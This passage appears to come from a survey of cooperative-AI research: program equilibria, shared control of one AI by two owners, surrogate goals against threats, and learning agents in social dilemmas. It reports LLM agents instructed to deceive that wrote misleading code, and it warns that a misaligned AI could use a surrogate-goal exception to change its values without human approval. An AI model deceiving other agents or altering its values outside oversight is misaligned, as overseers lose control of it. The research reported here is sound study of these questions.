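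When two such programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first again, and so on. At each step, the program has a probability ε of stopping the chain and cooperating. Each earlier program then copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 when ε is 5% and 99 when it is 1%.

With a smaller ε, the program takes longer to run but gives defectors fewer points on average. DefectBot gets 3 points against it with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. At ε = 5% that is 1.1 points, well below the 2 points from cooperating. Defecting is worthwhile only if ε is above one half.

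Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. In his program, the earlier rounds take place inside the simulation. He also shows that owners can convert other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way.

Simulation has a practical advantage over proof. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output, but anyone can run the network without understanding how it works. However, Oesterheld's program, like FairBot, does not exploit CooperateBot.

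It also works poorly with three or more players. With three, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. At ε = 5% that is 1.9, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Their programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its guaranteed minimum. They also proved that without a shared sequence, no program of this general type can sustain all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's exact copies can.

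Two designers might choose different methods. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* that FairBot and his own simulating program cooperate with each other. PrudentBot also cooperates with them, but it must be changed to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with high probability instead of always, because the simulating program occasionally cooperates even with DefectBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The result removes much of the need for designers to agree on a method, at least in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

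### Friendly designs that fail

Small changes to a program can reverse the outcome. Critch and colleagues studied a program called CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which looks for a proof that its opponent will defect and cooperates if it finds none. It seems friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates by default, and it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

Yet two CUPODs with high enough limits defect against each other. Let P be the statement that they both defect. A proof of P would cause both to defect, which would make P true, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem there is a proof of P. Both programs find this proof and defect. The logic is the same as for FairBot, except that the self-fulfilling prediction is mutual defection.

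A low limit causes a different failure. If CUPOD can read only 10 characters of proof, it cannot prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0 points. With a limit of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects.

Another design, DIMCID, defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Two DIMCIDs also defect against each other, although the rule sounds like sensible self-defence. The reverse design, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's, and two CIMCICs cooperate with each other.

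Some matches were still unsolved when the paper came out. Critch and his co-authors conjectured that a bounded FairBot would exploit CUPOD, but could not prove it. They also did not know whether PrudentBot has a version with a limited search. Experts could read two short programs in full and still not be sure how a game between them would end, which suggests that transparency alone may not make AI systems safe together.

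The paper extends the lesson to companies and governments, whose rules and staff are partly visible to outsiders. Institutions that cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other may stop cooperating once they do understand each other. Critch and colleagues advise that, before opening themselves to inspection, such institutions adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other side will. This advice is only an analogy to the theorems, because institutions do not search for formal proofs.

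### Whether the code is readable and genuine

All these results assume that each program receives the code its opponent will actually run. Barasz and colleagues called the perfectly reliable exchange of code "notably artificial", and concluded that they had shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. An owner could disclose the code of a FairBot but run a DefectBot. Preventing this requires a way to check which program is running, which is the verification problem of arms control applied to software instead of weapons.

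A program that checks its opponent's code carelessly can be misled even when the code is genuine. Oesterheld, talking to Filan, recalled an online tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words as a sign of cooperation. He thought that the winner had contained those words and defected anyway. This trick would not work on FairBot, which requires a proof about what the opponent does.

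Owners may also have good reasons for secrecy. When stock-trading programs compete, one firm's gain is usually another's loss, so a firm that revealed its program would mostly help its competitors. Disclosure is more attractive where both sides can gain from cooperation. Oesterheld's example was a charity that publishes the code of the AI system that decides its donations, so that other charities can respond to it.

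Modern AI systems are hard to read even when their owners disclose everything, because a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that have no obvious meaning individually. Another program can simulate the network without interpreting those numbers, but it would need to interpret them to prove how the network will behave.

Critch and colleagues argue that the results do not depend on strict logic. A reasoner needs to be able to represent programs, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and refer to the effort needed to derive a belief. They expect very general reasoners to have these abilities. They also proved a result that allows for chance. If each program cooperates with probability q after proving that the other will cooperate with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or 80% when q is 90%. This result still relies on proofs,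 so it does not show whether the informal judgements of a neural network would produce the same kind of cooperation.

### Language models that read and write programs

A language model can write a short, readable program to act on its behalf, even if the model itself is not readable. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models could understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they replaced nearly every name with a meaningless string.

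This suggests that models can follow the logic of a program instead of relying on its labels. But an agent that misjudges one opponent in eight could lose a lot when the stakes are high. The test is also easier than FairBot's task, since the opponent in the question always cooperates without reading anyone's code. The models had more trouble classifying programs that made random choices.

In a second experiment, agents running on the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and could rewrite them nine times after seeing their opponent's previous code. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it would help. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and were the only ones that often used code designed to mislead. Overall, they did not do much better than their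 opponents, and they took only moderate advantage of the cooperative agents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used these payoffs to model a population in which successful types become more common. Readable code did not reliably favour cooperation in this model. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

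These experiments are also weak evidence for the one-shot theory. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards, while the agents adapted by studying earlier games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs similar to tit for tat, and repeated play can support that kind of cooperation even when nobody can see the code.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar approach in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. A language model reads the other player's program, writes a response, and improves it using the scores and error reports from test runs. The method did well in several simple coordination games and in a task where players gather food together. The main difficulty in such games is choosing matching actions, so the results provide little evidence about players who would gain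 by defecting.

### Decision theory or safety research

The 2014 paper began at a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held in Berkeley in April 2013. LaVictoire, a co-author, announced it as one of three projects from the workshop and traced it to ideas about formalising decision theory. The paper compares the exchange of source code to Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice.

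That origin makes it debatable whether the paper counts as mitigation work, even though it came from an organisation devoted to AI safety. Yudkowsky, who had argued for a singleton in 2008, co-wrote it. His involvement shows that someone who preferred a single dominant system could still help develop tools for a world with many, but not that he had changed his mind about which world was safer.

Critch, by contrast, compared his work to Thomas Schelling's study of simple games at RAND, which led to a theory of nuclear deterrence. He argued that, before advanced AI arrives, researchers should explore how algorithms will deal with one another. MIRI and a grant from the Future of Life Institute's AI safety programme supported the research. Critch wrote that he had looked for the theorem largely because Christiano, a co-author of the 2014 paper, believed that a result of this kind should exist.

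## Bargaining, threats and shared control of one system

Most conflicts allow several settlements, and each side prefers a different one. Two governments might both want to avoid an AI race but disagree about who should control a joint project. Two AI systems might each demand most of a disputed resource and end up fighting over it. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't include this kind of disagreement, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Before 2019, the AI safety researchers working on disagreements over settlements included Critch, at MIRI and Berkeley, and several people at the Foundational Research Institute, which looked for ways to reduce suffering.

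### Compromise instead of a fight

Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. Suppose two groups are equally likely to win such a fight, and each values full control at 30, half control at 20 and no control at 0. Fighting is then worth an average of 15 to each group, even if it destroys nothing, while sharing control equally is worth 20.

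The gain from compromise depends on how much each group values a partial victory. If half control were worth only 10, both groups would rather fight, unless the fighting itself caused each of them losses of more than 5. Tomasik suggested encouraging compromise through, among other things, moral tolerance, democracy, trade, social stability and global governance. These could help people and nations reach a deal, but they don't specify how an AI should carry it out.

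### One AI with two owners

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked how a single AI should serve two owners who want different things. (Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn reward.) He was thinking of two countries that might build one very powerful system together, but may race to build separate ones if they can't agree on what it should do. Critch and Russell (2017) wrote in *Servant of Many Masters* that Critch's main motive was to prevent such a race, so this is clearly mitigation work.

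A natural way for owners to share an AI is to give each owner's goals a fixed weight and have the AI maximise the weighted total. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that this works for owners with the same beliefs, but Critch showed that owners with different beliefs can both expect a better outcome from another arrangement.

In his example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. With equal fixed weights, the robot cuts the cake in half and each gets 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this bet to an even split, although neither cares about the colour itself.

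Critch proved that every Pareto-optimal policy settles bets in this way. A policy is a rule for what the AI does after any series of observations, and it is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one owner better off without making the other worse off. Each owner's weight must change as the AI observes the world:

new weight ∝ starting weight × the probability the owner gave to what the AI observed

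If the owners start with equal weights, and Alice gave an observed event a probability of 0.8 while Bob gave it 0.2, the calculation is:

1. Multiply each starting weight by the owner's prediction: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for Alice, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for Bob.
2. Divide both results by their sum, 0.5, so that the new weights add up to 1.
3. Alice's weight is now 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2.

A second event with the same predictions would raise Alice's weight to 0.94. At a weight of 0.8, the robot gives her the whole cake, because that scores 0.8 × 30 = 24, while cutting it in half scores 20. At 0.6, it would still cut the cake in half, because giving Alice the whole cake would score only 18.

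The proof combines the two owners' outlooks into one imaginary problem, in which a hidden coin flip determines which owner is right about the world and whose goals count. The best policy for this problem is Pareto-optimal for the real owners. As evidence comes in, the AI updates its estimate of how the coin fell, as it would any other belief, and this changes the weight it gives each owner's goals. If the owners agree about the world, no observation favours either of them, so the weights stay fixed and the result is the same as Harsanyi's.

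These gains exist only in the owners' expectations. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the sensors. Their bet always produces a total of 30, while an even split would produce 40. An observer who thought red and green equally likely would expect each of them to get 15. Critch assumes that the owners have already compared their beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knew that Bob had evidence she lacked, she would do better to ask him about it than to bet against him.

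Pareto optimality also doesn't settle the starting weights, so the owners still have to bargain over them. Even a policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal, because any change in Bob's favour would leave her worse off. Each owner will compare the deal with what they could get alone. Critch listed this bargaining among the open problems, along with the incentive to lie. For example, Alice might exaggerate how well she could do without Bob so that he agrees to give her a higher weight.

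### Whether the losing owner would keep to the deal

Both owners may welcome the policy beforehand, but one will probably regret it. Critch and Russell noted that the benefits depend on the owners remaining willing to uphold the contract after it has settled their bets.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) examined this with a simple simulation. An agent with two owners moves across a grid that represents a frozen lake. The first owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the agent slips on 20% of its moves.

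In one run, the ice was not slippery, and the agent set off towards goal 2 but turned and went to goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Each success multiplied the second owner's weight, relative to the first's, by 0.8, so eight successes cut it to about 17% of its starting value. In the other run, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. The first owner had considered slipping impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero and could never recover. Any owner who is certain of something risks losing all influence over the AI after a single observation that contradicts it.

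Desai and colleagues then estimated how the losing owner would rate the deal at each point in a run, by running 100 simulations from that point under that owner's beliefs. In the first run, the second owner expected a good chance of success until the agent turned, and then the estimate dropped sharply. In the other run, the first owner knew after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1.

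From then on, the losing owner had no selfish reason to continue. Desai and colleagues recognised that such an owner might be tempted to end the cooperation, but their simulated owners had no way to do so. Real owners might try to seize the AI or build another, and they might still believe they had been right but unlucky. A treaty or some other authority would have to hold them to the contract. Guaranteeing each owner a minimum weight would make leaving less tempting, but both would give up part of what they hoped to gain from the bet.

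The experiment confirms that an agent can follow the theorem in a small world. It involved no negotiation, so it provides no evidence that real owners would accept such a contract.

### Making threats harmless

If bargaining fails, one side may turn to threats. The Foundational Research Institute was especially interested in limiting the damage when things go wrong. In 2016 Lukas Gloor argued there for fail-safe measures, precautions that would keep an AI project from causing vast suffering even if it failed to achieve what its designers wanted. He thought avoiding the worst outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right.

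Tobias Baumann applied similar thinking to threats. His proposal, which Baumann set out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, appeared on his own website in December 2017 and on the institute's blog in February 2018. He credited Oesterheld with first suggesting the idea in conversation. It works as follows:

1. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob could threaten to kill her unless she pays him.
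2. Before he does, Alice adopts an extra goal, called a surrogate goal. She now cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across.
3. She convinces Bob that she really has this goal.
4. Bob threatens to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.
5. Alice responds just as she would have responded to the death threat, so she is equally likely to pay.
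6. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the world contains a useless sphere and Alice is still alive.

Suppose Alice gives in to 70% of Bob's threats, and Bob carries out every threat she refuses. Without the surrogate goal, 30% of his threats end in her death. If she adopts it, those threats end in a sphere instead, and Bob still gets his money 70% of the time. The method doesn't prevent extortion, but it removes the worst result of a failed attempt.

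Baumann thought the method more realistic for advanced AI systems than for people, who cannot easily change what they care about. Without it, an AI that controlled valuable resources and had learned its owners' preferences would give a rival AI a reason to threaten the owners. He chose a very rare kind of sphere so that the new goal would not interfere with ordinary decisions. Alternatively, the AI could care about spheres only when somebody makes them to carry out a threat, but it would then need a reliable way to distinguish threats from offers of trade.

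### When surrogate goals fail

If Bob doesn't believe that Alice has changed, he will threaten her life as before, which leaves her no worse off than if she had never adopted the goal. But persuading him is awkward, because once Alice hates platinum spheres, she has a reason to hide it. Baumann suggested announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI from the start. A rival that can simulate the AI or read its code might also be able to check whether it has the goal.

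The surrogate goal can also change Alice's bargaining position. If making spheres is legal and murder is not, Bob can threaten her more easily, so she will face more extortion. If spheres are harder to make than death threats are to carry out, the change costs Bob money. He might then punish Alice, by harming what she originally cared about, to discourage her from adopting the goal. Baumann therefore wanted threats against either goal to be equally attractive, a condition he called threatener-neutrality. Alice might meet this condition at first but stop meeting it if platinum became cheaper.

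*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models an even harder case, in which threateners differ in ways that Alice can't observe. If some find it easier to threaten her with spheres and others with violence, a surrogate goal that matters as much to her as survival will deflect only the first group. Alice could deflect the others too by caring more about the spheres, but this would make extortion more profitable for everyone who already preferred spheres.

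Bob might also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. To make this less likely, Baumann suggested a goal with no upper limit, such as preventing larger and larger spheres, so that Bob could raise the stakes without adding a death threat. If Alice's relatives adopt different surrogate goals, Bob may still prefer to threaten her life, because that would frighten the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere would frighten only her. To avoid this, the relatives would have to coordinate their goals, but each might benefit from choosing a different one.

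Yudkowsky had considered a similar idea and rejected it as unstable, because an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to delete that goal or to protect it by adopting another. Baumann answered that the agent could also value keeping its new goals, but acknowledged that this might not be a satisfactory solution. At the end of 2018 the proposal was still an informal argument with many details unresolved.

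### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed the idea of surrogate goals into a general theory. A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the agents would have bargained.

The main example concerns two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament lets a commission of experts decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An army is always worth having, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so by default both commissions raise armies. If both also demand the desert, there is a war.

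The parliaments can't predict what the commissions will demand, but they can change the instructions. Each tells its commission to raise no army, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions must score it | Without armies, real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | (−3, −3) | (−3, −3) | (1, 1) |
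| **Only Aliceland demands** | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| **Neither demands** | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. Only the result of a clash changes, and it now gives each country 1 instead of −3. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, for example, the chance of a clash is 1/16 and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know these odds, because no outcome is worse for either country than before.

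Each parliament must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because if one country secretly kept its army, it would gain 5 and its neighbour would lose 5. Programs that read each other's code could enforce this condition.

The guarantee assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because a commission that knows a clash is really harmless may become bolder unless it fully accepts the artificial score.

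The same problem can arise before the agents receive their instructions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, successor to the Foundational Research Institute, warns in a research agenda that parties may demand more when they expect a safe Pareto improvement to soften the consequences, much as insured people may take less care. An AI that would have demanded half of a resource might demand 60%. Its rivals would then have a reason to refuse the arrangement, so the AI would have to show that their participation had not raised its demands.

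The timing of a surrogate goal may therefore matter. An AI that adopts the goal first decides how hard to bargain while it still has something to lose from threats, but one that fixes its demands before adopting the goal can be reckless without risk to itself. The Center also worries that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. It suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. That exception would need great care, since a misaligned AI could use it as an excuse to change its values in other ways.

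Parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which recreates the original bargaining problem on a smaller scale. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) studied programs that first compute what they would do by default and, if the result is wasteful, switch to an outcome that is better for both. According to the Center, they found conditions under which each party would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. But the parties must be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents, which most real negotiators can't do.

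### Selling the cost of a clash

In the desert example, the countries could replace war with a harmless outcome. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) showed that payments can help where no such outcome exists. Their most unusual scheme brings in an outside investor.

In the game of Chicken, two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9. In every other case, their payoffs add up to 6. Suppose the players write down their choices and promise an investor that if both wrote "dare", they will take one of the safe outcomes and pay the investor 24 between them. This leaves each with −9, the same as if both had dared, so neither has a reason to choose differently. If each dares one time in six, the contract is worth 24 × 1/36, or 2/3, to the investor, who can pay the players that sum in advance. Their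 average total then rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most that the game allows.

The investor profits when both players dare, so the scheme requires an investor who cannot influence them. The players must also be able to pay any sum they promise, which would be difficult to arrange if the alternative were a war.

In tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 options per player, allowing payments between players greatly increased how often a safe improvement existed and how much it was worth. Payments also tended to make the choice among improvements more contentious, because they let one player gain at the other's expense.

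### Surrogate goals in language models

The first experiment with surrogate goals in AI systems came more than eight years after Baumann's proposal. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models treat a threat to burn money as seriously as a threat to harm the user. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spend a sum on spreading damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same sum of its own money in the surrogate version.

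The researchers compared a model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat with its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one. They used several methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, taught a model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a message contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. In a variant, the researchers fine-tuned a model for the rewriting step.

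Each step of the procedure ran in a separate conversation, so the model making the decision never saw that the real threat was harmless. If it had known, it might have been less willing to give in, and the surrogate goal would have failed.

Fine-tuning matched the two responses most closely, the three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' chance of intervening by roughly 1–5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed that chance by about 9 points, and the simple prompt without step-by-step reasoning changed it by more than 10.

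These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, so the three-step procedure produced answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might follow a simple prompt better, but they might also more readily infer that burning money does the user no harm.

The experiment tested only whether the target of a threat would give in or refuse. No second agent chose which threat to make, so Oesterheld and colleagues could not observe whether a surrogate goal would deflect threats. In the version they tested, the model cares equally about ordinary threats and threats against the surrogate goal, so a threatener has no reason to prefer the second kind, which is harmless. They suggested making the model slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. This would give threateners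 a reason to target the surrogate goal, but a threatener who didn't know about it would meet more resistance and might carry out more threats against the user.

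## Learning agents in social dilemmas

FairBot and agents with surrogate goals behave as their designers specified. Since at least 1996, machine-learning researchers had studied how agents would behave in social dilemmas if they learned by trial and error instead. From about 2017 they used deep reinforcement learning, in which the learner is a neural network that can handle much more complex games. This research took place mostly outside organisations that called their work AI safety.

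### Scarcity and aggression

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates or defects with a single move. In real life, cooperation is usually a pattern of behaviour that takes some skill, such as fishing a lake without emptying it. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at Google's DeepMind studied games with this feature in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017).

To decide whether such a game is a social dilemma, they match cooperative and defecting policies against each other and average the scores. Let R be each side's score when both cooperate, P the score when both defect, T the score for defecting against a cooperator, and S the score for cooperating with a defector. The game is a sequential social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and there is a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.

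In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival for a while. Hitting the rival earns no points directly, but removing it leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when removal lasted longer.

In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more by catching it together than alone. Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explained that larger networks were better at learning the harder behavior in each game. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

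Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, an agent that removes a rival gives up some reward now to collect more later, so patient agents had more reason to be aggressive. In the theory of repeated games, by contrast, a longer future makes cooperation easier to sustain.

### Learning with the other agent in mind

The agents in these games were independent learners, meaning that each treated the other as part of its environment and ignored that the other was learning too. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed an alternative, LOLA, in which each agent accounts for its effect on the other's learning.

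Suppose a single number, θ₁, sets how agent 1 behaves, and θ₂ does the same for agent 2. Each agent's expected reward, V₁ or V₂, depends on both numbers. An independent learner repeatedly moves its own number in the direction that raises its reward:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁

Here ∂V₁/∂θ₁ is the rate at which V₁ rises with θ₁, and δ is the step size. LOLA adds a term:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

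The new term comes from looking one step ahead:

1. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is an independent learner and will change θ₂ by η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is agent 2's step size.
2. That change will alter agent 1's reward by about ∂V₁/∂θ₂ times as much.
3. Agent 1 works out how its own behaviour would affect agent 2's step, and adjusts θ₁ to steer that step in a profitable direction.

Real agents have many such numbers, so the full formula uses vectors and a matrix.

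A simplified repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose agent 1 always answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation with cooperation with probability θ₁. Agent 2 cooperates with probability θ₂ in every round. Their average scores are:

V₁ = 1 − θ₁θ₂ + 2θ₂

V₂ = 1 − θ₂ + 2θ₁θ₂

If θ₁ is 0.4 and θ₂ is 0.5, then ∂V₁/∂θ₁ is −0.5. Agent 1 loses points by returning favours, so an independent learner does it less and less. With η at 0.5, LOLA's extra term is 0.5 × 1.6 × 2 = 1.6. This raises the total to +1.1, so agent 1 learns to return favours more often. Once θ₁ passes 0.5, agent 2 earns more by cooperating than by defecting.

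Foerster and colleagues' own experiment let both agents learn, and each could respond differently to each outcome of the previous round. Their payoffs were the same as those used earlier minus 3, so mutual cooperation was worth −1 per round and mutual defection −2. The table gives averages over 50 training runs:

| | Reward per round | Probability of playing tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| **Two independent learners** | −1.98 | 20.8% |
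| **Two LOLA agents** | −1.06 | 81.0% |

Independent learners almost always ended in mutual defection, while LOLA agents usually learned to reciprocate. When the agents estimated the derivatives from experience instead of calculating them exactly, LOLA's reward fell only to −1.17.

An owner would also have a selfish reason to choose LOLA. In a separate comparison, two independent learners each got −1.99. If one switched to LOLA, it got −1.28 and its opponent got −1.54. If both switched, each got −1.04. LOLA was the better choice whichever of the two methods the opponent used. A more elaborate version that expected its opponent to use LOLA did worse against LOLA than LOLA itself did. Foerster and colleagues left open whether other kinds of attack could exploit the method.

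The main difficulty with using LOLA between rivals is that its basic form needs access to the other agent's internal settings. The researchers tested LOLA with and without this access in a game where a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer each other's settings from behaviour.

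LOLA's assumption about its opponent is also false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return, and presents a method that corrects the inconsistency. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor, which blends LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

### Conditional cooperation

LOLA requires a partner that is still learning. At Facebook's AI laboratory, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent that could meet an unfamiliar partner and play a single long game. It extends tit for tat to games where no single move counts as cooperation or defection:

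1. Before the game, the agent practises against a copy of itself. It learns a cooperative policy that maximises the two players' combined reward, and a selfish policy that maximises its own.
2. It starts the game with the cooperative policy. After each move, it simulates how much its partner gained compared with making the cooperative move.
3. If these gains add up to more than a set limit, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. It then returns to cooperation.

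Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in the coin game, which they had devised:

| Policy | Score against itself | Score against a selfish agent, compared with a selfish agent's own | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of being selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperative** | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| **Always selfish** | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| **Conditional** | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The conditional agent got most of the benefit of cooperation with far less risk of being exploited, and it was the only one of the three whose partner did better by cooperating. A selfish learner learned to cooperate when it trained against the conditional agent, but learned to grab every coin when it trained against an agent that always cooperated.

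Judging the partner by results was essential. Another agent defected forever after any move it did not expect, and it scored only 2 against itself because it treated harmless differences as defection. Agents from different developers would differ from one another at least as much.

However, the method assumes that both sides already agree on what counts as cooperation. If several cooperative outcomes divide the gains differently, the two sides face a bargaining problem, which Lerer and Peysakhovich left to later work.

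### Envy and guilt

The experiments with both of these methods involved only two players. In larger groups, an agent may not be able to punish a defector without also hurting everyone else. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried changing what agents find rewarding. They borrowed a model from economics in which people dislike unequal results:

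subjective reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead of others)

The α term represents envy and the β term guilt. The comparison uses recent rewards, so that the effect on agents comes soon after the behaviour that caused it.

In the game Harvest, five agents pick apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. If the agents strip an area, nothing grows there again. They can also fine one another, which takes 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the target. Ordinary learners exhausted the apples, but one envious agent among the five was enough to make the harvest sustainable.

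To see why from the formula, suppose the envious agent has 4 recent points, the other four have 10 each, and α is 5. The others are ahead by 6 on average, so envy subtracts 30 from the agent's reward. Fining one of them reduces this to 26.25, while the envious agent directly loses 1 point. An agent that is picking too fast is likely to be ahead, so the fines tend to punish that behaviour. But they also destroyed a large part of the group's total reward.

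Envy did not help in Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. Fines discourage overpicking, but they do not make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked better, and in groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned and the group collected many more apples. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that guilty agents were easy to exploit and that the method worked only if nearly the whole group felt guilt. A developer that gave its agents guilt could therefore lose out to one that did not.

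### Cooperating with people

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) used the most varied set of partners. It first compared 25 algorithms from economics, biology and computer science across many two-player repeated games. Only one, S++, ranked near the top on every measure and at every game length.

S++ chooses among a set of simple strategies, some of which offer a fair deal and some of which try to bully the other player. It considers only strategies that could reach its current target payoff. After every m rounds, it adjusts that target:

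new target = λᵐ × old target + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in those rounds

If λᵐ is 0.9, for example, a target of 3 and an average payoff of 1 give a new target of 2.8. When two copies of S++ play Chicken, each first tries to bully the other, then lowers its target and settles on a fair strategy.

S++ cooperated well with copies of itself but not with people. In four games, it and a human partner both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people did no better. Crandall and colleagues then created S#, which could also exchange messages from a fixed list before each round, such as proposals and threats. The messages were not binding, but they doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. The studies with S# involved 220 people and 472 repeated games.

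Pairs of S# programs cooperated more than pairs of people did, because S# usually kept its promises and did not abandon cooperation once it was established. Many people broke some of their promises, and many abandoned established cooperation, which almost always reduced their earnings. A later paper, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, notes that S# often fails to cooperate with people when it cannot talk to them.

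### Evidence about powerful AI

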